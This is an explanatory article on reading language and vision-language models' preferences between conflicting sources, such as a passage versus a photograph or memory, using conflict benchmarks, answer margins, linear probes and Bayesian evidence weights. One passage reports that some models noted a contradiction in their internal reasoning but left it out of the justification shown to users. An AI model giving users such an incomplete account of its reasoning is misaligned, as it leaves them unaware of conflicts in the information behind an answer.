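# Reading model preferences from hidden states with conflicting inputs and linear probes

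## What it means to read a preference from hidden states

Language models often have more than one source of information to answer from. A vision-language model may receive a photograph and a written passage with a question. A model attached to a search engine has both the passages it retrieves and the facts it learned in training. Sometimes these sources support different answers, and the model's answer shows which one it followed in that case. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, look for traces of that choice in the vectors a model computes on the way to its answer. Their usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier or regression that uses a weighted sum of a vector's entries to predict which source the answer will follow. The weights define a direction in the space of vectors, and several groups have shifted models' vectors along such directions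 to change the models' answers.

A conflict sample is an input in which two sources support different answers to the same question. For example, in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) ask a model "What color is the sky?" and give it a passage in which the sky is overcast and gray, along with a photograph of a clear blue sky. They treat neither gray nor blue as correct, so the item measures which source the model favors, not how well it reads or sees.

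### From tokens to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, using a lookup table called the embedding matrix. For images, a vision encoder turns the photograph into vectors, and another component maps those into the same space as the token vectors. That component can be as simple as a single linear transformation, according to *LatentLens* (2026). The model then processes the sky photograph as extra vectors in the same sequence as the vectors for the passage and the question.

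The sequence then passes through the model's layers, of which a mid-sized model has a few dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward part, which transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that for any one token

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + feedforward output(ℓ)

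where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers communicate through it. This makes hidden states a sensible place to look. Whatever an early layer works out about the passage or the photograph has to travel through these vectors if it is to affect the answer.

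Most researchers read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In these models, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. If the passage comes before a photograph, the hidden states over the passage cannot reflect the photograph.

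After the final layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a prediction of the next token. It normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, to give each token a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by their sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains these parts in detail. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the calculation as p = softmax(W_U LN(h_L)), where W_U is the unembedding matrix, LN the normalization and h_L the final hidden state.

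For the sky question the formula gets simpler. Softmax divides the scores for "gray" and "blue" by the same total, so the total cancels when one compares them:

log p(gray) − log p(blue) = logit(gray) − logit(blue) = (u_gray − u_blue) · LN(h_L)

Here u_gray is the unembedding vector for "gray", and each answer is a single token. The left-hand side is the answer margin, which is positive when the model gives the text's answer the higher logit. If the logit for "gray" is 5 and the logit for "blue" is 4, the margin is 1, and "gray" is about 2.7 times as probable as "blue".

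So the last layer always has a direction that reads off the choice between gray and blue, and nobody needs to train a probe to find it. But that direction only distinguishes those two words. If the passage and the photograph swap colors, so that the text now supports blue, the same direction points toward the image. If the question is how many boats are in the harbor, the direction is useless. A preference direction must meet a stricter requirement, since its projection should separate text-following from image-following whatever the two answers are.

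### What counts as a source preference

A source preference is a tendency to follow one source over another across many items where the two give different answers. A single answer of "gray" is weak evidence of one, because the photograph may have been dim or "gray" may have been the likelier word. A model that prefers text should answer "gray" to the sky question when the passage says gray and the photograph shows blue, and "blue" when the contents are swapped. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, also aim to separate this tendency from knowledge and comprehension, because a model that cannot make out the photograph will follow the passage by default. In their benchmark, every model answers more than 95% of questions correctly when given only the text or only the image.

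Such patterns can be quite regular. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair disagreed on one attribute, and the researchers attributed them to different sources, such as a government agency and a social media user. The conflict here is between two supplied passages, and the preference concerns the sources they are attributed to. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and measured how much the attributions changed the answer probabilities. All 13 models ranked the four types of source transitively. For example, a model that favored government over newspapers and newspapers over private individuals also favored government over private individuals. Eleven models ranked government and newspapers above private individuals and social media users.

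"Preference" here means a regularity in a model's outputs. It does not imply that the model feels anything about newspapers. Schuster and colleagues write that when models pick up human credibility judgments from training data, this "does not make them entities that have preferences themselves". The word also does not imply that the model endorses the preference. When the same researchers asked the models outright which of two sources was more credible, the stated preference significantly reversed the behavioral one in 38 of 195 comparisons.

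A model's preference also isn't a sound judgment of reliability, because duplicated text easily overrides its ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues gave models a table from a government source and two identical copies of a conflicting table, both from the same social media user. All the models switched to the repeated table, even though the second copy added no evidence. When the researchers instead named two different users above a single copy, which does add a source, the models still preferred the government table.

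### Conflicts, probes and directions

The method joins two lines of research that began separately, one of them in question answering. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, and asked again. In their example, the altered passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answers Germany. "Germany" no longer appears in the passage, so the answer must come from what the model learned in training. The answer a model gives without a passage is called its parametric answer. They measured this behavior with a memorization ratio, which is the share of original answers among the cases where the model gave either the original or the substitute. Models trained on a set of news questions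 went back to the original answer up to 75% of the time, compared with up to 20% for those trained on Natural Questions, a set of search queries. The ratio also rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

Those models were small by present standards, and language models don't always show the same tendency. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that in claim verification, conflicts often push models toward the supplied passage instead. The experimental design has held up better than the particular result, but it is purely behavioral and doesn't show what happens between input and answer.

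Probes come from work on image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on the features at each of many layers to predict what the image showed, without changing the network itself. In ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. Later layers are computed from earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about the image, but they make that information easier for a linear classifier to use.

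In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, with its weights still random. Passing the images through these random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%, so a probe can do well on features that no training has shaped.

The linear representation hypothesis connects probes to steering. It holds that a model represents a high-level concept, such as whether a text is in French or English, as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) found people using the phrase in several senses. Some meant that word pairs such as king and queen, or man and woman, differ by parallel vectors. Others meant that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector to the model's representation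 changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. Park and colleagues proved that these senses coincide under a suitable choice of geometry, but their proof covers only the representation just before the unembedding step, while most probing uses hidden states from earlier layers.

The linear representation hypothesis is not settled in general. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family". The strong version is that every feature is a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list clear counterexamples to it, such as some models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed case was not one of those features. Lee and colleagues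 conclude that the claim becomes testable only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Finding a direction for French gives little reason to expect one for "follow the passage".

A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers define the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Researchers first used linear probes to classify whether a square held a black or a white piece, and accuracy was only 62 to 75%. Accuracy rose to 99% when they relabeled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The model had represented the pieces linearly, but by whose turn it was rather than by color.

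### Three claims that need separate tests

Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe on hidden states from a thousand conflict samples like the sky question, and on new samples it predicts nine times out of ten whether the answer will follow the passage or the photograph. This accuracy on unseen samples supports the claim that the preference is decodable, meaning that a linear function of the hidden state predicts it.

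Claiming that the model uses what a probe reads goes further than claiming that the probe can read it. A hidden state can hold a lot of information, and the later layers may not use the direction the probe has found. Lee and colleagues criticize the literature for often conflating the two claims, which they call representation formation and representation use. Testing for use requires intervening by shifting the hidden state along the direction while the model runs and checking whether its answer about the sky changes from gray to blue.

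Even a direction that passes both tests may be mislabeled. If the questions are multiple choice and the text-supported answer is always option A, a direction that means "answer A" would predict text-following perfectly, and adding it to the hidden state would produce text-following, even though the direction has nothing to do with sources. More steering on the same data cannot expose the mistake. That requires data in which the text-supported answer is not always option A. Park and colleagues make a similar point about probes in general. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness.

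Input order is a less artificial case. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) reports that, across vision and speech models, placing an image or audio attachment after the conflicting text consistently shifts judgments toward the attachment. If every conflict sample puts the photograph last, an apparent preference for images may be partly a preference for the last input, and a probe trained on those samples can't distinguish the two.

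Published work does not always separate these claims. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied models that take text, images and audio, and trained a probe at every layer to predict which of the three the answer would follow. Accuracy rose in the middle-to-late layers, and they concluded that the preference itself emerges there. The probes show only that a linear readout can predict the choice from those layers onward. The models might compute the choice in earlier layers, in a form that a linear probe misses. Yan and colleagues shuffled the answer options, which rules out option position as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues also steer their models, so their evidence bears on whether the models use the information that the probes read.

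### Why anyone wants the readout

Such conflicts occur in practice. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found that Google Search returned results supporting different answers for about 25% of the unambiguous factual questions they tested. They also cite a survey in which about 23% of pregnant women reported finding conflicting medical information on different websites. Barua and colleagues identify noisy sensors and human error as other causes. Someone who runs a retrieval system would want to know whether an answer is based on the retrieved page or on outdated information the model learned in training.

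Augenstein's group compared real retrieved evidence with the synthetic datasets common in this field. They found that the synthetic data exaggerate the effect of knowledge conflicts, which are rare in retrieved evidence. This is compatible with the figure from Liu and colleagues, because they count a question as conflicting if any two of up to ten search results lead to different answers. But a readout developed on examples like a gray sky versus a blue one may encounter such clear disagreements only occasionally in real retrieved evidence.

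Yan and colleagues used probes trained on conflict samples to detect hallucinations on POPE, a benchmark for image-text hallucination. They reasoned that a model often makes things up when the wrong input dominates. The probes reached an AUROC of 94% averaged over three models, while probes on earlier layers scored 51%. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 50%.

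An alarm like this only requires that the preference be decodable from the hidden states. It can even rely on a surface feature, a property such as input order that is merely correlated with the preference, as long as the correlation holds in the data. Reliable steering requires a direction that encodes the preference itself. Suppose a hospital wants its model to trust the scan over an error-prone written note, so it shifts the hidden states along a direction that researchers have labeled "follow the image". If the direction actually encodes "follow the later input", the shift will work while the scan comes last, but it will favor the note once a software update puts the note last.

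## Building conflicting inputs and scoring the candidate answers

A good conflict sample is harder to make than the sky question suggests. The model has to be able to answer from each source alone, and the sources should differ only on the point the question is about. Researchers then need a score that shows which answer the model prefers and how strongly.

### How MC2 was made

Zhang and colleagues, for example, built their MC2 benchmark from the photographs, questions and answers in an existing visual question-answering dataset. For each item, they gave two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, the photograph's caption, the question and the answer. They asked the models for a different answer and a short passage supporting it. The passage had to stay within the scene described in the caption, and for counting questions the new answer had to be off by one or two. In one item, the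 photograph shows five people, while the passage describes three boys playing Frisbee and a fourth tying his shoelaces.

The researchers then filtered the items using two fairly weak vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B. They kept items that these models could answer correctly from the photograph and from the passage, expecting that stronger models could do the same. Three people checked each item to confirm that both sources supported their intended answers and that the answers conflicted. They corrected or discarded items that failed. The final set had 2,000 items, 250 for each of eight tasks: sports, attributes, sentiment, position, counting, color, activities and objects.

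The accuracy of over 95% from either source alone is an average over the eight tasks, and some results are lower. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered only 84.4% of the counting questions correctly from the photograph. When the passage gave a different count, it followed the photograph 2.4% of the time. Miscounting can explain only a small part of that drop, but a cruder benchmark could not have ruled it out as the main cause. LLaVA-1.5-7B's single-source accuracy is high partly because that model was used to help select the items.

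Keeping the rest of the scene fixed proved harder. One MC2 question asks what the cows in the back are doing. The photograph shows them running, but the passage describes three sheep eating grass. A model that answers "running" may prefer the photograph, or it may give that answer because the passage never mentions cows. Another question asks the color of trees that are white in the photograph and green in the passage. Most trees are green, so the model's prior knowledge supports the passage's answer.

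Barua and colleagues handled the single-source check differently. They built 2,765 items from three datasets, scored both answers with only one source present, and reported how often the model favored the answer that source supported. Models did so in 92 to 96% of items when given only the passage, but in only 69 to 91% when given only the image, depending on the model and dataset. The lowest figure came from Gemma3-4B on a set of real-world scenes, where the model failed to favor the image's answer in nearly a third of items even without a conflicting passage. When the model follows the text on those items, that is poor evidence that it prefers text.

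### What the models chose

Zhang and colleagues rewrote every question to have two answer options and asked it twice, swapping the options the second time. They counted an answer only if the model chose the same one both times. Their summary measure is the vision ratio, the number of answers that follow the image divided by the number that follow either the image or the text. They tested 20 open models and GPT-4o-mini, and 14 of the 21 followed the text more often than the image.

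| Model | Followed image | Followed text | Dropped | Vision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.9% | 77.2% | 10.9% | 13.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.9% | 58.6% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| InternVL3-14B | 45.8% | 37.5% | 16.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.2% | 35.4% | 12.4% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.0% | 33.4% | 14.6% | 60.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 69.5% | 15.8% | 14.7% | 81.5% |

Larger models within a family followed the image more. The ratio also rose with general visual ability. Across ten models, its rank correlation with average accuracy on seven other benchmarks was 0.964. So a model may follow images more because it favors them or because it extracts more information from them.

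These averages combine tasks with very different results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the photograph in 65.6% of sports questions and the text in 12.8%. On sentiment questions, such as whether a girl looks happy or bored, it followed the photograph in 18.0% and the text in 68.8%. With a different mix of tasks, the same model would have appeared to favor the text. Instructions also changed the results. InternVL3-14B followed the image in 88.2% of items when told to rely on it, and in 24.0% when told to rely on the text.

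### When one source is the model's memory

To learn what a model answers from memory, researchers first have to ask it the question without a passage. The simplest method, used in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), has the model complete a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" once, always taking the most probable next token, and treats the result as the parametric answer. The prompt then supplies a contradicting statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy. Answers that match neither France nor Italy go into a separate class.

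One correct answer doesn't show whether a model firmly remembers a fact or guessed it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, asked each multiple-choice question repeatedly, with some randomness in the sampling. They kept a question only if every model in the study answered it correctly at least 80% of the time. Of 150 questions, 142 could support a plausible conflict, and 86 of those passed the accuracy test. Asking repeatedly also helps when a model's memory contains more than one answer, as it may for facts that change or that people dispute. For this, Augenstein describes using semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the model's answers varies.

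Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the prompt instead. They showed the model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model accepted one answer under every wording and rejected its rival, which guards against a model that agrees with whatever it is shown. From a pool of roughly 13,670 questions, 6,217 survived for Qwen2.5-7B and only 177 for OLMo2-7B, so the two models' source preferences would be measured on very different questions. Luo and colleagues avoid that by using only facts that all their models have learned, but this limits their sample to widely known facts.

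Without checking that a model remembers a fact, we can mistake ignorance for a preference for the passage. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about the same fact. When asked who wrote a book, small models almost never gave the correct answer. But GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models got none of these questions right even without a false statement, so their answers are not evidence that they preferred the passage to their memory.

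The wording of the rival passage also affects whether the model follows it. Replacing a name throughout a passage can leave text that no longer makes sense, and the model may reject it for that reason. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models have followed the context 96% of the time when given fluent passages written to contradict their memory. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the rate of context-supported answers rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points.

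To isolate the effect of a false claim, Luo and colleagues gave a language model a question and one answer, either correct or plausible but wrong, and had it write a confident explanation of that answer without telling it which kind it had. The true and false documents came from identical instructions, so they differ in the claim but have roughly the same style and format.

An answer that differs from the model's memory may not come from the passage either. *Three Regimes* cites earlier work in which an unrelated passage, such as one about medieval poetry placed before a question about a film, made models abandon their trained answer in over 60% of cases. A run with an irrelevant passage of similar length gives the proper baseline. Scoring should also include a separate class for answers that match neither source, since otherwise it would count every answer that differs from memory as following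 the passage.

### The answer margin

Choices show only which answer won. The answer margin shows by how much:

m = log P(text or context answer | prompt) − log P(rival answer | prompt)

The prompt includes the question and any supplied sources. A margin m of 0 means the two answers are equally probable, and 1/(1 + e^−m) gives the probability of the text answer when only these two answers are considered. A positive margin indicates a preference for text or context, whereas a high vision ratio indicates a preference for images.

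For one-token answers, the margin is just the difference between the two logits, as in the gray and blue example.

Longer answers lose this simplicity. One item from Barua and colleagues asks for an invoice number, which is 100001 in the image and 52479 in the passage. Suppose the model writes these numbers over several tokens. The log probability of the whole answer is then

log P(a) = Σ_i log P(a_i | prompt, a_1, …, a_(i−1))

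To score a candidate answer, researchers feed it into the model one token at a time and record the probability of each next token, as in *JET* (2026). The softmax totals still cancel at the first token because both answers follow the same prompt. From the second token on, the preceding text differs between the answers, and so do the totals, so subtracting the answers' logits no longer gives the margin.

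Each additional token can only lower an answer's total log probability, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Barua and colleagues therefore divide each answer's total by its number of tokens. This can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the text answer is a single token with log probability −1.0, and the image answer has three tokens with log probabilities −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. The totals are −1.0 and −1.2, so the margin (text minus image) is 0.2, which favors the text. The averages are −1.0 and −0.4, so the length-normalized margin is −0.6, which favors the image.

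Whether to use the total or the average log probability depends on the purpose. The total measures how likely the model is to write the exact answer. The average can favor long names whose endings are nearly certain once the model has begun them. When the answers differ in length, the difference between their averages is also no longer a true log ratio of their probabilities. Writing a rival answer with the same number of tokens avoids the problem.

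Scoring is also a problem when one answer is the beginning of another, as with "New York" and "New York City", because the probability of the shorter string includes every case in which the model continues to the longer one. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that the answer stops there, which makes the candidates mutually exclusive. Barua and colleagues leave end-of-answer tokens out of their scores, so their margin lacks this correction.

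### When the score misses the answer

Scoring only the first token saves computation, but it fails if both answers begin with the same token. For example, "San Diego" and "San Francisco" would tie at a margin of zero. The shared token can also be a space. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a space before each of five options in a rating task made them all start with the same space token in seven models, so their first-token scores were constant. Researchers have to tokenize the options as continuations of the actual prompt, since the preceding text can change how they split into tokens.

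A failure that is harder to notice occurs when the model is about to write neither answer. Guo and colleagues showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. Three Qwen3 models almost always began by answering the multiple-choice question with a letter. In one test on Qwen3-4B, the five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10^−15. Dividing each number's probability by their sum still gave what looked like an ordinary forecast. Averaged over the three models, these forecasts ranked readers' success no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to 0.62.

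Barua and colleagues had a similar problem with Gemma3. The model tended to begin an answer with "No", while their listed candidate was "no". In 90 test items, the two candidate tokens had a median combined probability of 3 × 10^−8 where the answers diverged. Adding "The answer is" before the candidate raised this to 0.595. Without those words, the margin would have partly measured a preference about capitalization.

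Low combined probability is a warning, but the comparison can still be useful. Guo and colleagues also compared "True" with "False" in a setting where both were extremely improbable, and the relative score still predicted whether the model's trivia answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.86. They recommend adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens, examining the model's unrestricted output, and testing whether the score tracks what it is supposed to measure.

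The wording of the question can matter more than any of these details. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. A margin therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and a claim about the model in general requires testing several wordings.

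### Options, letters and order

Presenting the answers as options A and B reduces each answer to one token, so neither its length nor its spelling directly affects the score. But the model may favor a letter or a position. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3 gave its highest probability to A under both orderings of the same list.

Asking twice makes it possible to separate the two influences. Suppose the margin is 0.7 when the text answer comes first, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67 for that answer. With the order swapped, the margin is −0.3, or a probability of 0.43. If a source effect s and a position effect p simply add up, then

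s + p = 0.7 and s − p = −0.3

Half the sum of the margins gives s = 0.2, a slight preference for text, and half the difference gives p = 0.5, a stronger preference for whichever answer comes first. The model would choose the first answer both times, even though its average margin favors text.

This calculation assumes that the position effect is the same size in both orders. Researchers cannot test that assumption with only two margins, because some pair of values for s and p will always fit them exactly. The position effect also combines the effect of being listed first with the effect of being labeled A, unless the researchers vary order and label separately.

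MC2's rule would discard the item because the model changed its answer. Under the additive assumption, the rule keeps an item only if its source effect is larger in magnitude than its position effect. With p = 0.5, it discards every item whose source effect lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The rule needs only the model's choices, so it also works when a model's probabilities are unavailable. But it removes weak preferences, which makes the model look more decisive on the remaining items than on the original sample.

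Discarding inconsistent items can also change the balance between sources. For example, suppose 100 items have a position effect of 0.5, and the source effect is 0.2 toward text in 60 of them and 1.0 toward the image in the other 40. Averaging the two orders counts 60 items as favoring text and 40 as favoring the image, for a vision ratio of 40%. Discarding inconsistent items removes the 60 text-leaning items, because their position effect is larger than their source effect, and raises the vision ratio to 100%.

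Real samples are less extreme, but the dropped answers can still matter. In MC2, they include answers that changed with the order and answers that matched neither source. If all of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's dropped items counted toward the image, the image's share would be 41.4%, so the model would still be text-leaning. For InternVL3-14B, the image's share could range from 45.8% to 62.5%, so its slight visual preference depends on leaving those items out. A probe trained only on the remaining items would learn from the clearer cases, and its accuracy on them could overstate how well it handles close ones.

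### Choosing an answer and writing one

Margins are more useful than counts for studying gradual changes and for fitting a regression to hidden states, because counts such as the vision ratio treat a margin of 0.01 and a margin of 5 as the same choice. But counts extend more easily to several sources, since a margin compares only two answers at a time. When text, image and audio all conflict, as in the work of Yan and colleagues, researchers can report a selection rate for each source.

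Users mostly see written answers. Barua and colleagues tested whether the sign of the margin predicts the answer a model reaches after reasoning. They took 100 items from each of their three datasets, at 36 combinations of image blur and text noise, and asked each multiple-choice question twice, swapping the answers' letters the second time. The models could reason for up to 512 tokens before choosing. Depending on the model, they chose the same answer both times in 75 to 80% of the pairs. In the rest, order still affected the answer after reasoning.

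Among the consistent pairs, the final choice agreed with the sign of the margin 75.3 to 82.0% of the time. Agreement was 63 to 69% for the third of pairs with the smallest margins and 82 to 94% for the third with the largest, so the margin predicts the reasoned answer fairly well when it is large but only weakly near zero. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because they exclude pairs where the choice changed with the letters. The models also had only two options, so the figures don't measure how often a model would have written something else.

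Zhang and colleagues compared the automatic vision ratios with human judgments. Three annotators read four models' written reasoning on 100 items and decided which source each response relied on. The ratios from these judgments differed from the automatic ones by 2.7 percentage points on average. The two methods agree closely on overall tendencies but may still disagree on individual items.

Fouilhé and colleagues let models write up to ten tokens and compared the results with log-probability scores. Across models, the two methods gave almost the same rates of remembered answers, with a correlation of about 0.98. For context-supported answers, the correlation was only 0.73, mainly because the models sometimes wrote a third answer. Scoring only two candidates forces each of those cases into one category, so confusion can look like a preference for one source.

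The belief a model appears to hold can depend on the question format. In a yes-or-no test by Sun and colleagues, Mistral-7B accepted certain answers and rejected the competing ones. The researchers later gave it four options, told it to rely on its own belief and supplied a passage that supported the answer it had accepted. It was right only 46.6% of the time. The later prompt allowed the model to select several options, which may explain some of the failures.

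Written answers can be a worse measure than probability scores. In the reader-forecasting task, Guo and colleagues also recorded the number the model wrote after answering the quoted question. This number predicted the reader's success less well than the probability score taken after the added opening words. Qwen3-14B, for example, wrote 70 for 232 of 240 passages, so its written numbers barely distinguished one passage from another.

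A written answer lets a model mention the conflict. Luo and colleagues asked five recent models for a short justification along with a multiple-choice answer, and only about a third of the responses pointed out that the document contradicted the model's prior knowledge. Gemini and two open-weight models noted the contradiction more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user. Sometimes a model flagged the problem and adopted the document's answer anyway, so its choice would look the same as that of a model that had not detected the conflict.

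## Whether the answer margin measures preference or strength of evidence

Suppose a model answers "gray" to the sky question with a margin of 2. The model may favor text in general, or this passage may be clearer than this photograph, and the margin alone cannot distinguish the two. The check used for MC2, that the model can answer from either source alone, only partly helps, because the model could still be 99% sure of the passage's answer and 60% sure of the photograph's. A label taken from the margin therefore mixes the model's preference for a source with the strength of the evidence in that source.

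Psychologists faced the same problem when studying the human senses. As Barua and colleagues recount, early researchers explained conflicts between senses by saying that one sense dominates. Later experimenters blurred what people saw and found that the dominant sense could change. The explanation that became popular is that people combine their senses, giving each more influence when it is more reliable. Barua and colleagues tested whether vision-language models do something similar.

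### Separating evidence from weight

Their method requires four margins for the same two answers. The margin is s when the model gets the question with both sources, s_T with the passage alone, s_V with the photograph alone, and π₀ with neither. π₀ is the prior, the model's leaning between "gray" and "blue" before it has any evidence about this sky.

Bayes' rule says that the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how much better the evidence fits one answer than the other. In logarithms, with t for the passage and v for the photograph, this becomes

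s = log [P(t, v | gray) / P(t, v | blue)] + π₀

Barua and colleagues then assume that, for a given answer, the model treats the passage and the photograph as independent. Under that assumption P(t, v | gray) = P(t | gray) × P(v | gray), and likewise for blue, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

s = e_T + e_V + π₀

Here e_T = log [P(t | gray) / P(t | blue)] is the evidence from the text, and e_V is the same quantity for the image. In the sky question, e_T should be positive and e_V negative.

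A language model gives probabilities for answers, not for passages or photographs, so researchers can't read e_T directly from its output. But applying Bayes' rule to the passage alone gives s_T = e_T + π₀, so e_T = s_T − π₀. Likewise, e_V = s_V − π₀. Substituting these into the sum gives s = s_T + s_V − π₀, where π₀ is subtracted once because both single-source margins include it.

For an observer like this, each source counts as much in combination as it does alone. A real model might discount one of them when both are present, so Barua and colleagues add two weights:

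s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

The evidence terms vary by item, while the weights are constant across a dataset. If β_T/β_V is above 1, the model gives text more weight than the image, however strong the evidence from each is.

Suppose a model gives text a weight of β_T = 0.6 and images a weight of β_V = 1, the evidence is e_T = 2.88 from the text and e_V = −1 from the image, and the prior is 0. The margin is then 0.6 × 2.88 − 1 = 0.73, which gives the text's answer a probability of 0.67. The model follows the text because the text evidence is stronger, even though it weights the image more. Someone who saw only the margin would conclude that the model prefers text.

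Qwen3.5-4B's results on RealworldQA, a set of real-world scenes, were close to this. The text weight was 0.48 and the image weight was 0.71. The average evidence was 4.77 from the text and −1.65 from the image, and the average prior was −0.10. With these values, the rule gives an average margin of about 1.0 in favor of the text.

### Testing the weighted rule

Two weights can always be fitted to some data, so Barua and colleagues tested whether the fitted weights predict margins in new conditions. They used six levels of degradation for each source, including none. They blurred the images and replaced a growing share of each passage's words, up to all of them, with random words from other passages. Combining the image and passage levels gave 36 versions of each item. They fitted the weights on the 11 versions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the margins of different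 items in the 25 versions in which both were degraded.

The table shows how much of the variation in the margins three rules explained (R², averaged over the three datasets). The last two columns give ranges across the datasets for the weight ratio and for the ratio of average text evidence to average image evidence on clean inputs.

| Model | R², stronger source only | R², unweighted sum | R², weighted sum | β_T/β_V | Text/image evidence |
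|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |

The "stronger source only" rule predicts that the joint margin equals whichever single-source margin is larger in absolute value. It did worst for every model, so the weaker source also affects the margin. The unweighted sum did clearly worse than the weighted sum, which supports using weights. More complicated rules barely improved the fit. Adding a term that lets the strength of one source change the influence of the other raised R² by at most 0.001. A random forest, which can fit almost any relationship between the evidence and the margin, improved on the weighted sum by at most 0.015 when the researchers trained both on all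 36 versions.

The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. In a second experiment, Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels instead of blurring them, and weakened the passages while keeping them fluent. One passage originally describes skis with the brand name Rossignol clearly visible. In later versions the name is only faintly visible, and the last version mentions no brand. Weights from the first experiment predicted the new margins almost as well as refitted weights did, with R² at most 0.021 lower. Across seven models, including three larger ones, refitting changed the ratio β_T/β_V by less than 10% in every dataset.

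There is good evidence that much text-following comes from strong text. On clean inputs, the average evidence from the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as that from the image for every model and dataset. This is unsurprising, because the passage states its answer outright, while the model has to work out the answer from the image. Gemma3 leans toward text more than Qwen3.5 or GLM-4.6V does, yet it weights text and image evidence nearly equally on two of the three datasets. Qwen3.5 weights image evidence more on all three, but it still leans further toward text from scanned documents to everyday photographs to RealworldQA, as the ratio of text evidence to image evidence rises.

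### What the weights leave out

The evidence terms come from the model's own answers, so they depend on how well the model handles each source as well as on the source's quality. A weak e_V can result from a murky photograph or from a model that reads photographs badly, and a strong e_T can result from a well-supported passage or from a model that accepts whatever text it is given. If a model accepts text too readily even when text is its only input, the rule counts that tendency as evidence. The weights capture only what changes when the sources are presented together, which is narrower than what most people mean by favoring text.

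Some of the weights also depend on how they are fitted. On RealworldQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a weight ratio of 1.44 when Barua and colleagues fit individual items, but 1.09 when they fit the average margin in each condition, which is statistically compatible with equal weights. Noise in the measured evidence may explain part of the gap, since it tends to pull fitted weights toward zero, especially for the noisier source. The ratios for Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V favor the image under both methods.

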